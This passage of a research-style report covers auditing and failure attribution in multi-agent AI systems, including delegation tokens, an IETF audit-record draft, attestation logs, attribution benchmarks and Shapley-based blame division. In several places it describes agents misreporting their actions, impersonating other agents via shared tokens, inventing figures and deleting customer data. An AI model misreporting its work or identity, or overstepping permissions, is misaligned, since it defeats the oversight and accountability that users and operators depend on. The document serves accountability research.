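      "sub": "planner-1"
    }
  }
}
```

The first two fields identify the server that issued the token and the service that should accept it. `scope` lists the permitted actions, and `exp` is the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The outer `act` names the current actor, the coder. The `act` inside it names the planner, which held the authority before it. A longer chain has more levels, and the deepest names the earliest agent. The tester's token would have `tester-1` in place of `coder-1`, and the planner's would name only `planner-1`.

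The storage service could now record that coder-1 deleted the folder on behalf of employee-17, but only if it logs the `act` claim. If it logs only `sub`, its entry for the deletion will look the same as before.

RFC 8693 requires a service to consider only the top-level claims and the current actor when deciding whether to allow a request. The nested names of earlier actors are only for information. The storage service could refuse a request because it came from the coder, but not because the planner was earlier in the chain.

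The chain also includes only agents that obtained a token. A Claude Code sub-agent shares the session's connection to an outside server, so a coder running as a sub-agent would present the planner's token. The log would then list the planner as the agent that deleted the folder, and the server's valid signature would make this mistake look more trustworthy than the old entry, which listed only the employee's name.

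Few agent systems seem to do even this much. Darinor (2026, *Your Agent Is Impersonating You*) believes that most still impersonate the user.

### Records from the user, the agent and the service

A token doesn't contain the employee's request or the planner's brief. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) propose a way to connect both to the resulting action. Kühlewind works at Ericsson and Birkholz at Fraunhofer SIT, a German research institute. They published the first version in May 2026 and the latest in September.

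In one example, a user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To ask for a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents went wrong.

Under the proposal, each party records its own behaviour. The user's software records prompts and approvals, the agents record their actions and the authority they pass on, and the services record the requests they receive. A shared context sent with each request links these records. It contains an identifier for the whole piece of work, a reference to the event that led to the current one, and the names of the current actor and the party it acts for. Claude Code's `traceparent` already does part of this, but Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that such tracing would need to be extended to cover identity,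 delegation and permissions.

They define four types of record:

| Record | Contents | In the invented session |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Prompts, responses, approvals and refusals, including dialogue between agents | The employee's request with the exception, and the planner's brief without it |
| Delegation | Who gave authority to whom, for what and with which limits | The planner gives the coder the right to delete files |
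| Action | An operation, recorded where it took effect | The coder deletes the folder on behalf of the employee |
| Authorization transition | A change in permission, such as a grant, an approval or an expiry | The employee's original grant, and later the expiry of the coder's token |

The interaction records are the most useful for finding the cause. A delegation record would show that the planner let the coder delete files, but not that the planner had described the whole data folder as obsolete. That description is in the brief, which counts as dialogue between agents.

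The draft's sample records, which all belong to the same piece of work, show what an auditor could learn from the order of events. At 10:00, an agent creates a calendar event, using permission to write to the calendar. At 10:01, it gives a sub-agent permission to send email. At 10:02, the user approves a change from read-only to write access for the calendar. In a real run, an auditor would ask why the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the approval and where the agent got its permission to send email. The action record alone would not have raised either question. Kühlewind and Birkholz offer the samples only as illustrations, so these discrepancies are presumably accidental.

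As authority passes along the chain, no actor may remove earlier actors or change their order. The coder could start another agent and add it to the end, but it could not delete the planner to make it look as if the employee had authorized the coder directly. This rule protects only the names already in the chain, so it doesn't help if the coder uses the planner's token.

The draft also keeps the chain in two forms. One is the nested `act` claim, which the server's signature protects. The other is a flat list of names that can travel in ordinary web headers, where an agent could alter it more easily. The draft lists a method for reconciling the two as future work.

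Other details are unfinished too. The sample token has the agent in `sub` and no `act` claim, although according to the text a human user should be the `sub` of every token in the run. In the overview, the agent writes the action records, but in the definition they are written at the boundary where the action took effect, which would often be the service. Which one writes the record matters considerably if the agent and the service later disagree.

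### Why an agent's own record cannot settle a dispute

Suppose the coder reports that it removed some obsolete sample data, but the storage service recorded a request to delete the customer folder. The service's record is better evidence of what the coder deleted, because it describes the request as it arrived. The coder's report describes what the coder believed it was doing. Whoever runs the coder can usually edit its files, so the report may also have changed since it was written.

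Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that an agent's records of itself are useful for monitoring. But they argue that such records can't give an outsider "non-repudiation", meaning evidence its producer cannot later disown. They therefore want the records stored separately from the agent.

A company's log has the same weakness when the company is a party to the dispute. *EP Architecture* (2026), a separate proposal, argues that a log under an operator's control is not, by itself, evidence that others can use against a dishonest operator. Customers who lost their data, for example, would have good reason to doubt a log that only the company could edit.

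The same proposal adds that a deployment within one trusted organisation can use ordinary logging if it never needs to give outsiders independent proof. This covers a large share of one-user sessions. An engineer deciding whether to fix the planner or the coder has no motive to forge the log, and needs complete records more than tamper-proof ones. Independent records become worthwhile when the agents belong to different companies, as in the flight example, or when someone outside the company bears the loss.

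In the September version, Kühlewind and Birkholz also allow each agent to run its own store and send its records to the store of the agent it is dealing with. They acknowledge that this requires more trust in whoever runs the agent. This arrangement is still better than a purely private log, because an operator who later changed a record would have to explain why the other agent's copy was different.

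### What attestation and an append-only log prove

Attestation is evidence about the conditions in which a record was created. In its strongest form, the machine measures the software it is running, typically by computing a digital fingerprint, and signs the measurement with a protected key. A separate verifier compares the measurement with the values expected for that software. The record then comes with evidence of what software was running, and how it was configured, when the action took place. The draft also allows weaker forms, such as an agent signing its own record, which shows only that someone with the agent's key vouched for it.

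Even strong attestation may not help tell sub-agents apart. The coder and the tester run the same program on the same machine, so their measurements could be identical. Separate keys would distinguish them if neither could use the other's key.

When someone submits a signed record to an append-only log, the log adds it to the end of its sequence and returns a receipt. From then on, nobody can credibly deny that the record existed with that content, and the log's operator can't show different histories to different auditors. If the employer had registered the planner's brief on the day of the deletion, it could not later have substituted a version that mentioned the customer data.

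But the employer could have altered the brief before registering it, or never registered it at all. To reduce this risk, the draft calls for registering important records before they leave the system that produced them, or as soon as a network connection is available.

With both kinds of evidence, an investigator could be confident that the brief was genuine and that nobody had changed it since registration. This evidence would not prove that deleting the folder was sensible, or that the brief caused the deletion. The investigator would still have to judge whether the coder would have deleted the folder if the brief had been correct. The log would also preserve any wrong explanation the coder had recorded of its own action.

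In the proposal, an auditor checks whether the agents' behaviour matched the user's intent and the permissions in force at the time. The permissions help little in the invented session, because every agent was allowed to delete files. To judge intent, the auditor has to read the employee's message and decide how clear the exception was. Kühlewind and Birkholz list further problems that they do not solve: a service that refuses to record what happened, operators who collude across all the roles, and the alignment of the model itself.

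### Services that cannot read or check the names

Soon after the first version appeared, Kieran Sweeney, an engineer building a product for delegating credentials, pointed out that many websites don't use OAuth for their own customers. He described a consumer whose agent shops across many retail sites, such as eBay and small Shopify stores. Some of these sites recognise a customer only by a session cookie, the small piece of data that keeps a browser signed in. The cookie has no place for an `act` claim, so the retailer sees only the customer. Sweeney asked for a form of receipt that works without OAuth, and for guidance on chains in which some steps use cookies or plain keys.

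The draft partly addresses this by letting the shared context travel in web headers or in separate records, so the agent's side could keep a continuous trail. But a retailer that ignores those headers will not connect its own record to the trail, which then lacks independent evidence of the purchase. The September version still relies on OAuth for authority and delegation.

The gap is wider for coding agents because much of their work involves no service, as with the collision over test data in the clog-cli run. The draft treats the file system and the command line as tools that should check each agent's authority and record each request, but an ordinary file system checks only the account making the request.

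Other services can read the agent's name but cannot check it. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, wants to distinguish an engineer's activity on AWS from that of an agent on the engineer's laptop. He divides the problem into detecting the agent, proving its presence to a remote identity provider (the server that verifies users' identities), and recording the result in AWS's activity log. A new AWS feature solves the last part. He considers detection fairly easy because coding agents identify themselves to the programs they start. Claude Code, for example, sets the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_SESSION_ID`.

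Proving it is harder, because any program on the laptop can set or clear that variable. An identity provider that relies on the variable is signing a statement it hasn't checked. The signature on an `act` claim shows which server issued it, but the claim is only as reliable as that server's information. The variable also identifies only the session, so by itself it could not distinguish the coder from the tester.

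An unverified agent name is still useful for tracing accidents, which make up most of the cases so far. The sub-agent that overwrote Codex's source file had no apparent reason to hide its identity. A compromised agent, or a company defending itself against a claim, may have reason to misreport which agent acted. The draft addresses this with attestation, which is hard to rely on when the machine is a laptop under its user's full control.

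### The privacy of the person behind the agent

A chain that lets an auditor follow an agent across services could also let other people track its user. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. These instructions would reveal far more than a list of the airline websites the agent visited. Flanagan is most concerned about identifiers that let different services combine what they know about one person.

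Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest several ways to limit what the records reveal. A public log could hold only a fingerprint of a conversation, with the text stored elsewhere. Agents could use a different identifier for each service, or encrypt the chain so that only a particular auditor can read it. At the edge of a company, a code that only the company can interpret could replace the list of agents. They concede that some information would still leak, since registering even a fingerprint reveals that an interaction took place and when.

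Some of these protections weaken the evidence. If only the employer can translate the code into names, an outside investigator again depends on the employer, although registering the mapping earlier would make it hard to change. A fingerprint can confirm that a copy of the planner's brief is authentic, but it can't recreate the brief once the company has deleted the text.

Flanagan also argues that a service can often check that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. This seems a sensible default. The storage service needs to know that the coder may delete files in a certain folder, but the employer could keep the employee's name private until there is something to investigate.

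### Whether short-lived sub-agents need identities

A coder agent may exist for two minutes, and a session may create more than a hundred agents like it. Flanagan describes a discussion at a November meeting about whether an identifier refers to a piece of software or to one running copy of it. She asks what a service needs to know when it deals with a sub-agent that another agent started.

Giving each agent its own credentials often adds very little. If the planner, the coder and the tester have the same rights and the same employer, the storage service will treat them alike. The employer can tell them apart by the `agent_id` in Claude Code's traces, as long as something links the trace to the service's log. Separate credentials are also less useful than they appear if all three agents run under one account on one machine, because the coder might be able to read the tester's key.

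Kühlewind and Birkholz nevertheless treat a sub-agent as a full agent. It receives its own entry in the chain, narrower permissions than its parent, and normally a short-lived credential tied to a key it generates itself. The narrower permissions are the best argument for this. If the tester's token allowed changes only to temporary files, the tester could not have deleted the customer data, and an investigator could rule it out at once.

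But narrower permissions might not have prevented the loss. The planner treated the whole data folder as obsolete, so it would probably have requested permission to delete all of it. A limit would have helped only if it had come from the employee's instruction, such as a rule that no agent in the session could delete customer data.

So giving each sub-agent its own credential, rather than just an identifier in the log, is worthwhile mainly when sub-agents have different permissions or when an outsider may need to verify which one acted.

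### The proposal at the IETF

The draft is a submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, including OAuth. Anyone can submit a draft, and this one is an individual submission without the IETF's endorsement. The September version expires on 11 March 2027 unless Kühlewind and Birkholz replace it. If the IETF published the architecture, it would be an informational document, and later documents would set the standards for record formats and for additions to protocols such as OAuth.

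Those documents would need a working group. In May 2026, Kühlewind sought to form one, called AUDIT, by requesting a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF describes as an initial discussion of a topic. The IETF marked the request "Declined" on 6 July without recording a reason in its history.

Overlap with existing groups is an obvious objection, whether or not it influenced that decision. Kühlewind's request lists six areas of overlap, including OAuth, WIMSE (identities for running programs), RATS (attestation) and SCITT (append-only logs). The WIMSE group's agenda for its July IETF meeting already included agent authentication and step-by-step delegation. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) proposes a competing set of audit records, designed to let a company prove to a regulator that its agents followed the rules.

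Kühlewind answers the objection by asking for only one entirely new element, a data model for the records. The rest of the request is for extensions to existing standards and rules for using them. An existing group could perhaps take on this work. The argument for a new group is that each existing one handles a single part, such as tokens or attestation, while the main purpose here is to connect a user's request to a service's action. But depending on other groups could cause delays, because ten of the 15 normative references in the architecture are still drafts.

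The session took place at the next attempt, during the IETF meeting in San Francisco on 14–20 November. The 90-minute agenda excluded presentations of proposed solutions. It allotted ten minutes to an overview by Kühlewind and half an hour to open discussion of the group's scope and charter, followed by questions to the room.

Flanagan's account confirms that the session took place, but it is unclear whether the participants supported a working group. A show of hands would not have settled the question. The draft minutes of a similar session in July, the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026), state that such polls are not binding and that the mailing list has to confirm any consensus.

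Companies can already name agents in their tokens using RFC 8693, published in January 2020, and don't need to wait for a working group. But without a common format for audit records, the user with the unwanted business-class ticket would still have to persuade three companies to compare their logs.

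## Using models to find the agent that caused a failure

Even if the three companies compared their logs, someone would still have to read them and work out where the booking went wrong. This is slow even for experts, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. They call the task failure attribution, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible from the record of a failed run.

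### The decisive error

Most researchers define "responsible" in the same way as Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. They treat a run as a numbered sequence of steps, with one agent acting at each. To test agent i's mistake at step t, imagine replacing it with a correct action. Everything before step t stays the same, and the later steps change to follow from the correction. If the run would then have succeeded, the mistake is a decisive error:

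Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(original run) = 1 and Z(corrected run) = 0; otherwise Δ(i, t) = 0

Z is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that succeeds, so Δ is 1 only when the correction turns failure into success. If a run contains several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause. In the invented session, the earliest decisive error would be the planner's faulty brief. The coder could also have saved the data by looking inside the folder, but its mistake came later.

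Zhang and colleagues used this definition to build Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, and each contributed one short run. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system in which an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web or read files. The task in every run was to answer a question that takes some research.

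Three experts labelled the runs, spending 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours on them, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. Often several agents had made mistakes, and the experts had to pick the most serious one, a choice that Zhang and colleagues admit can be subjective. The experts did not rerun the systems with the mistakes corrected, so the labels are also judgements about what would have happened.

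The first results, from 2025, were poor. GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when it read the whole record at once. It found the exact step more often when it went through the record one step at a time, but still in only 14.2% of cases. On the short runs, when it read everything at once, it found the step less often than random guessing would have.

In that study, all three methods tested correctly identified the agent most often responsible for Magentic-One's failures. A company may therefore be able to use such methods to learn which of its agents most needs work, even when many of the verdicts on individual failures are wrong.

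### Complete records and repeated runs

Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate that the missing inputs make reliable attribution impossible in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, published in April, contains 220 failures, with every agent's full input and the software needed to rerun each system. Some failures come from a single coding agent, whose planning and tool-use components count as separate agents.

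The best method that only read the records was itself an agent, which could look up individual steps as needed. Running on GPT-4o, it found the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3% when it was also given the correct answer to the task or, for coding tasks, the test results. Without them, it found the agent in 59.1% of cases and the step in 26.1%.

Hiding the agents' inputs lowered its accuracy from 66% to 56% in identifying the responsible agent and from 30% to 19% in identifying the step. This gives a rough idea of what a company loses when its logs leave out prompts and briefs. The planner's brief, for example, would have looked reasonable to anyone who had not seen the employee's message.

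Chen and colleagues also tested a method that selected up to three suspect steps, replayed the run, and changed the request at each suspect step to steer the agent away from the mistake. It then checked the next three steps for improvement. This raised accuracy in identifying the step that caused the failure from 30.3% to 33.3%, about six more failures out of 220, but barely changed accuracy in identifying the agent. The replays did not continue to the end of each run, because many runs would have failed later for other reasons, so they could not show whether a correction would have made the whole run succeed.

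### An invented fact and a missed check

TraceElephant also defines the responsible step differently. Suppose a team of agents is writing a report about a company. At step 3, a researcher agent invents a sales figure. At step 4, a writer agent puts it in the report. At step 5, a checker agent, whose job is to compare every figure with its source, approves the report, and the user receives a false figure.

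Under Who&When's definition, the researcher is responsible. Correcting either step 3 or step 5 would have saved the report, so both mistakes are decisive, and step 3 came first.

TraceElephant attributes a failure to the earliest step at which it became inevitable. After step 3, the report could still have turned out right, because the checker was supposed to catch such mistakes. No agent was left to catch the mistake after step 5, so the checker is responsible by this definition.

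The earliest-error rule is more useful for fixing the source of a problem. If the researcher often invents figures, some will get past even a good checker. But under this rule, a checker is almost never responsible for missing a mistake, because the mistake itself came earlier. A company that relied on this rule alone could run a useless checker for months without noticing.

TraceElephant's rule is better for testing safeguards, which matters because nobody can yet fully stop language models from inventing facts. Its weakness is that adding a checker shifts responsibility to the checker for every mistake it misses, however careless the other agents are.

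It is also hard to apply literally. A language model's output varies, so there is always some chance that a later agent will notice a mistake, and failure would rarely be inevitable before the last step. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whether a later agent was explicitly responsible for catching the mistake. That works only if someone has assigned the responsibility. In the invented session, nobody had told the coder to inspect the folder, so the planner is responsible under both definitions. If the coder's standing instructions had required an inspection, the coder would be responsible under TraceElephant's definition.

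An investigator can report both the origin of the mistake and the missed check, but a benchmark needs a single correct answer, so the same verdict can be right on Who&When and wrong on TraceElephant.

### Methods from September and October 2026

Four recent methods start by mapping which steps used information from which earlier steps. The map helps them distinguish the step that introduced a mistake from the steps that passed it on.

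In September, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method that first lists everything in the record that looks wrong. It links two steps if a model judges that the earlier one was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. After choosing a suspect, it searches backward and forward through the linked steps and has a model estimate how the run would have ended if the agents had made no mistakes up to each point. If no single correction would have prevented the failure, the method chooses the step whose correction would have helped most.

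In one of DCFA's test cases, a team of agents had to find the missing character in a short program. A browsing agent returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator accepted them at step 9, and an assistant made up an answer from them at step 12. DCFA attributed the failure to step 12, partly because the agents could still have filled the earlier gaps. This reasoning is close to TraceElephant's, even though DCFA was tested on Who&When.

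*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that works backwards from the point where the failure became visible. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat the same failed attempt. EMFA narrows the record to at most four candidates and asks a model which correction would have made the run succeed. Without the search for loops, step-level accuracy on the short runs fell from 50.0% to 33.3%.

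*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for long records. The method divides a record into segments, and a model reads each segment in full alongside summaries of the others, so it can see the details without losing track of the whole run.

*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), by contrast, concentrates on how agents use what they receive. In its example, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidential birthplaces farthest apart, but the next agent reported Honolulu and Quincy. A map of which outputs each agent drew on shows that this agent relied on the program's output, but not that it misread the result. BLADE has a model judge, for each important handoff, whether the receiving agent used the information properly, introduced an error, passed one on or repaired one. In tests on four sets of failures, the map alone had mixed effects, while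 adding these judgements raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in every set.

These papers' scores are not directly comparable, because they used different models and DCFA also received the correct answers. The fairest comparison comes from Deng and colleagues, who ran eight methods on the same recent models. The table gives their results with GLM-5.2, the model on which DeFA did best:

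| Method | Agents found, Who&When | Steps found, Who&When | Steps found, Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 69.0% |
| Repeatedly halving the record | 54.9% | 31.5% | 64.3% |
| Best score among four other methods | 63.6% | 43.5% | 72.0% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 80.3% |

Better methods seem to have helped more than better models. In 2025, GPT-4o found about 10% of the steps that caused failures in Who&When when it read the whole record at once. The three models that Deng and colleagues used found only 15% to 18% that way, but each found about half with DeFA.

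The other papers also report gains over older methods, though some are small. Using GPT-4o and without being given the correct answers, EMFA found 32.8% of the steps in Magentic-One's runs, compared with 29.3% for the previous best method. The difference is two runs out of 58 and could easily be chance. EMFA also did worse with three newer models than with GPT-4o, perhaps because its prompts suited GPT-4o. DCFA showed a more convincing gain, averaging 44.8% on the short runs across six models, compared with 32.3% for the best older method in the same test.

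Long records are still difficult. DeFA found the right step in only 17.2% of the Who&When runs with 33 to 130 steps, and a session with dozens of sub-agents could easily have thousands of steps. None of these papers tested the strongest models available by the autumn of 2026, which might do considerably better.

### Why the scores on Who&When Pro are higher

Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures made on purpose. According to *ReCast* (2026), which uses the benchmark, its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes the labels much more reliable than an expert's guess, because removing the error restores a run known to have succeeded.

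Inserted errors seem easier to find than natural ones. BLADE found the labelled step in 80.9% of Magentic-One's failures with inserted errors and in 31.0% of its natural failures. Differences in length and task probably explain part of the gap. The inserted errors also stood out more. When BLADE flagged a step as introducing an error, that step was the labelled one in 59.5% of cases with inserted errors but only 11.9% on Who&When.

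Guo and colleagues also found that some records revealed the inserted error. In 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs, it was the only step that didn't match the orchestrator's log, which still contained the original instruction. They removed this clue before testing, but a method that reads the unfiltered records could use it. A company's results on its own failures are therefore likely to be closer to those on Who&When, and may be worse if its records are long.

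Deng and colleagues also tested DeFA in a more practical way that doesn't depend on anyone's labels. They used its diagnoses in a tool that turns an agent's failures into written advice for later tasks. The agents solved a share of spreadsheet tasks 6 to 15 percentage points higher with DeFA's diagnoses than with the tool's own.

These methods can already help developers improve a system, where a wrong verdict wastes some effort. Using them to decide who should be held responsible for a loss would be much riskier. Wang and colleagues say that DCFA is a diagnostic aid and not a mechanism for judgement or accountability.

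### Imagined corrections and real ones

Most of these methods estimate the effect of the correction that the definition of a decisive error requires, without actually making it. *Who Broke the System?* (2026), which presents a similar method, acknowledges that its model approximates the test by reasoning about the record. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that this is not enough. They say an investigator who blames something in an agent's history should restore the run to an earlier point, change only that part of the history, and let the agent continue. They would also accept a method validated against such tests. In the invented session, the test would mean restoring the files and the coder's context, correcting the brief, and seeing whether the coder still deleted the folder.

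Restoring a run exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies had identical digital fingerprints and behaved identically to one another in all 24 situations tested, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, and saving that too removed every difference. The experiment used no language model and the final outcome never changed, so it shows how a replay can go wrong but not how often this would mislead anyone.

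Language models add randomness that a customer using one over the internet may be unable to reproduce, so a single rerun proves little. The investigator should run the coder several times with the original brief and several times with the corrected one. If it deleted the folder in nine out of ten runs with the original and in none with the correction, the brief would very probably be the cause. If it deleted the folder in only half the runs with the original, the brief would have made the loss more likely but not certain.

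These reruns would also need a copy of the customer data, or a realistic substitute, in a place where the coder could safely delete it.

### Tracing a statement back to its sources

Sometimes an investigator has a narrower question, such as why an agent made a particular statement. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer, "your travel insurance will provide a full refund". Existing methods look for the earlier messages that most influenced this sentence. In this case they point to the message just before it, which confirms that the booking was cancelled but doesn't mention insurance.

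At each step of the search, Tokengeist scores the earlier messages, for instance by how much attention the model pays to them, and keeps up to three. It searches again from any that came from the agent. If a message is a tool's result, Tokengeist goes to the request that produced it. It stops at messages from the user or the system. In the example, it finds the agent's earlier decision that the customer was eligible, then traces that decision to the customer's health reason for cancelling and a booking record that the agent had looked up with the customer's ID.

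Across four open-weight models, searching once found 11% to 38% of the original sources, and repeating the search found 82% to 94%. Language models produced the reference answers and people checked only a sample, so the exact figures are less certain than the size of the improvement. Tokengeist can also use one model to analyse a conversation that another produced, so people can use it with agents whose internals are not public.

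In a session with sub-agents, Tokengeist would have to connect the coder's conversation to the planner's. Otherwise, a trace that started from the coder's report could stop at the planner's brief, as if the brief were a user's message. Even with that change, Tokengeist would only find what a statement was based on, and the planner's mistake was to leave something out. The trace might lead to the employee's message, but the investigator would still have to notice that part of the message never reached the coder.

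### When two agents write at once

The definitions of failure attribution in Who&When, TraceElephant, EMFA, *AgenTracer* (2025) and *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) all assume that exactly one agent acts at each step. This assumption suits systems whose agents take turns, but not parallel coding agents, which often write to the same files at once.

Sorting all the actions by time and treating them as turns is the obvious solution, but it can give strange results. Suppose the collision over test data in the clog-cli run had ruined the program. Either sub-agent could have prevented the collision by choosing another folder, so both choices would be decisive errors. Under the earliest-error rule, the Markdown sub-agent, whose data was overwritten, would be responsible because it wrote first. If the JSON sub-agent had started a moment sooner, it would have been responsible instead.

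Under TraceElephant's definition, the Markdown sub-agent would probably not be at fault for writing first, because the run could still have succeeded at that point. The JSON sub-agent might be at fault for replacing the data. But whether the replacement made failure inevitable would depend partly on timing, since the Markdown sub-agent might already have finished its tests.

Who&When's definition can also fail to identify an agent. Suppose the coder and the tester had both deleted the customer folder at the same moment because of unrelated mistakes. Correcting either mistake alone would not have saved the data, because the other agent would still have deleted it, so neither mistake is decisive. Zhang and colleagues allow later steps to change after a correction, but neither deletion came later. If the simultaneous action could change as well, both mistakes would be decisive and neither would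 be the earliest. DCFA's fallback doesn't help, because the data would still be lost if only one mistake were corrected.

Actions logged at different times can still overlap, because a language model takes time to produce an action. *Position* (2026), a paper about controlling concurrent agents, describes an agent that reads a configuration file, which another agent then changes, so the first agent's work conflicts with the new version. In a log sorted by time, the change comes before the conflicting work, so the first agent seems to have ignored it. To avoid this mistake, an investigator needs to know which version of the file the first agent had read, and when.

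Some papers relax the assumption that a single agent caused each failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) questions whether every failure has one correct explanation, and *ASCon* (2026) allows several faulty agents, each with several faulty steps. Both still assign each step to one agent. BLADE's tests include a system in which agents debate in rounds, which is a little closer to parallel work, but each label still names only one agent, along with a round.

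A definition for parallel agents would have to cover corrections to groups of actions. In the double deletion, an investigator would correct the coder's action alone, then the tester's alone, then both, and find that only correcting both saves the data. This is easy with two agents, but one suspect action from each of 20 sub-agents gives 1,048,575 possible groups, too many to rerun the session for each. When several corrections would each have worked, or only a combination would, it may be fairer to divide the blame among the agents than to name one.

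## Dividing credit and blame for a shared result

An investigator needs a rule for dividing blame among several agents, and different rules can give the same agent all of the blame or none. Researchers call this problem credit assignment, whether the shared result is good or bad. Most of them study it to train teams of agents, where an agent learns the wrong lesson if it is rewarded for its teammates' work, but the same calculations apply to dividing blame for a failed session.

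### Leave-one-out and the Shapley value

Both basic rules compare what different groups of agents would achieve. Let v(S) be the result of group S, for example 1 if the group completes the task and 0 if it doesn't.

Leave-one-out subtracts the result the team would have had without agent i from the result of the whole team:

credit of i = v(everyone) − v(everyone except i)

As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, Wolpert and Tumer studied this rule in 2001 under the name "difference rewards".

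The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, also considers every smaller group. Imagine that the agents join the team one at a time, and each gets credit for the improvement it makes on joining. An agent's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. For a team of n agents:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the Shapley value the canonical starting point for dividing contributions.

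Suppose agent A writes a report that needs one figure, and agents B and C both look the figure up. The task succeeds if A and at least one of the other two take part. Without A there is no report, so leave-one-out gives A a credit of 1. B and C each get 0, because if either is removed, the other still supplies the figure. If a company removed both B and C because they had no credit, the task would fail.

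The Shapley value avoids this mistake. The three agents can join in six orders, and A completes the team in the four where it doesn't come first. B completes it in the order A, B, C, and C completes it in the order A, C, B. The values are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C, which add up to 1, the value of the whole result.

To divide blame, let v(S) be 1 if the mistakes of the agents in S would be enough to cause the loss, and 0 otherwise. In the double deletion by the coder and the tester, either mistake alone was enough, so leave-one-out gives both agents 0. Under the Shapley value, the agent who comes first in an ordering gets all of the blame for that ordering. Each agent comes first in half of the orderings, so each gets 1/2.

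The Shapley value also gives each agent 1/2 when two patches work separately but fail together, as in the price service that returned an old price. This hides an important difference, because either agent alone could have prevented the price failure but not the double deletion. Leave-one-out shows the difference by giving both agents 1 for the patches and 0 for the deletion.

### Actual causation and degree of responsibility

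The Shapley value also does not depend on timing. If the coder had deleted the folder a minute before the tester's command ran, only the coder's command would have destroyed anything. Both values would still be 1/2, because v depends only on which agents made a mistake.

Actual causation is the question of which events caused a particular outcome. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern explain a definition by Halpern and Pearl with a story about Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's aim is perfect, so the bottle would have broken even if Suzy hadn't thrown. Checking only whether the outcome would have happened anyway would therefore wrongly rule out Suzy's throw as a cause.

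Halpern and Pearl describe a situation with equations that show how each event depends on the others. An event X is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some contingency, an imagined setting of the other events, in which the outcome depends on X. Changing X there prevents the outcome. Restoring X brings it back, even if the events between X and the outcome go as they really did.
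3. X includes nothing superfluous. Suzy's throw is a cause, but "Suzy threw and sneezed" is not.

Suzy's throw passes because, in the contingency where Billy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on her throw. Billy's throw fails the last part of the second condition. If Suzy doesn't throw, whether the bottle breaks depends on his throw, but his rock actually hit nothing, and restoring that fact means the bottle survives even though he throws. By the same reasoning, a coder that deletes the folder first is a cause of the loss, and a tester that tries to delete it afterward is not.

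Chockler and Halpern turn this yes-or-no answer into a degree of responsibility:

degree of responsibility = 1/(1 + k)

X's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other events that would have to change before the outcome depended on X. If X is not a cause, the degree is 0. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) gives the example of an election won 11 to 0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. If the vote is 6 to 5, each vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. Chockler reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

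In the simultaneous deletion, one other event has to change before either agent's action affects the outcome, so each has a degree of 1/2. If the coder deletes first, it keeps its 1/2 and the tester's degree falls to 0, just as for Suzy and Billy. The coder's degree is only 1/2, even though it alone destroyed the data, because the data would have been lost anyway. The degree also depends on which contingencies count as realistic. If an investigator allowed one in which the coder does nothing and the tester's command still fails, the coder's degree would be 1.

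| Situation | Leave-one-out | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report succeeds if A works with B or C | 1, 0, 0 | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Coder and tester delete the folder at once | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Coder deletes it before the tester tries to | 0, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 0 |
| Two patches fail only in combination | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
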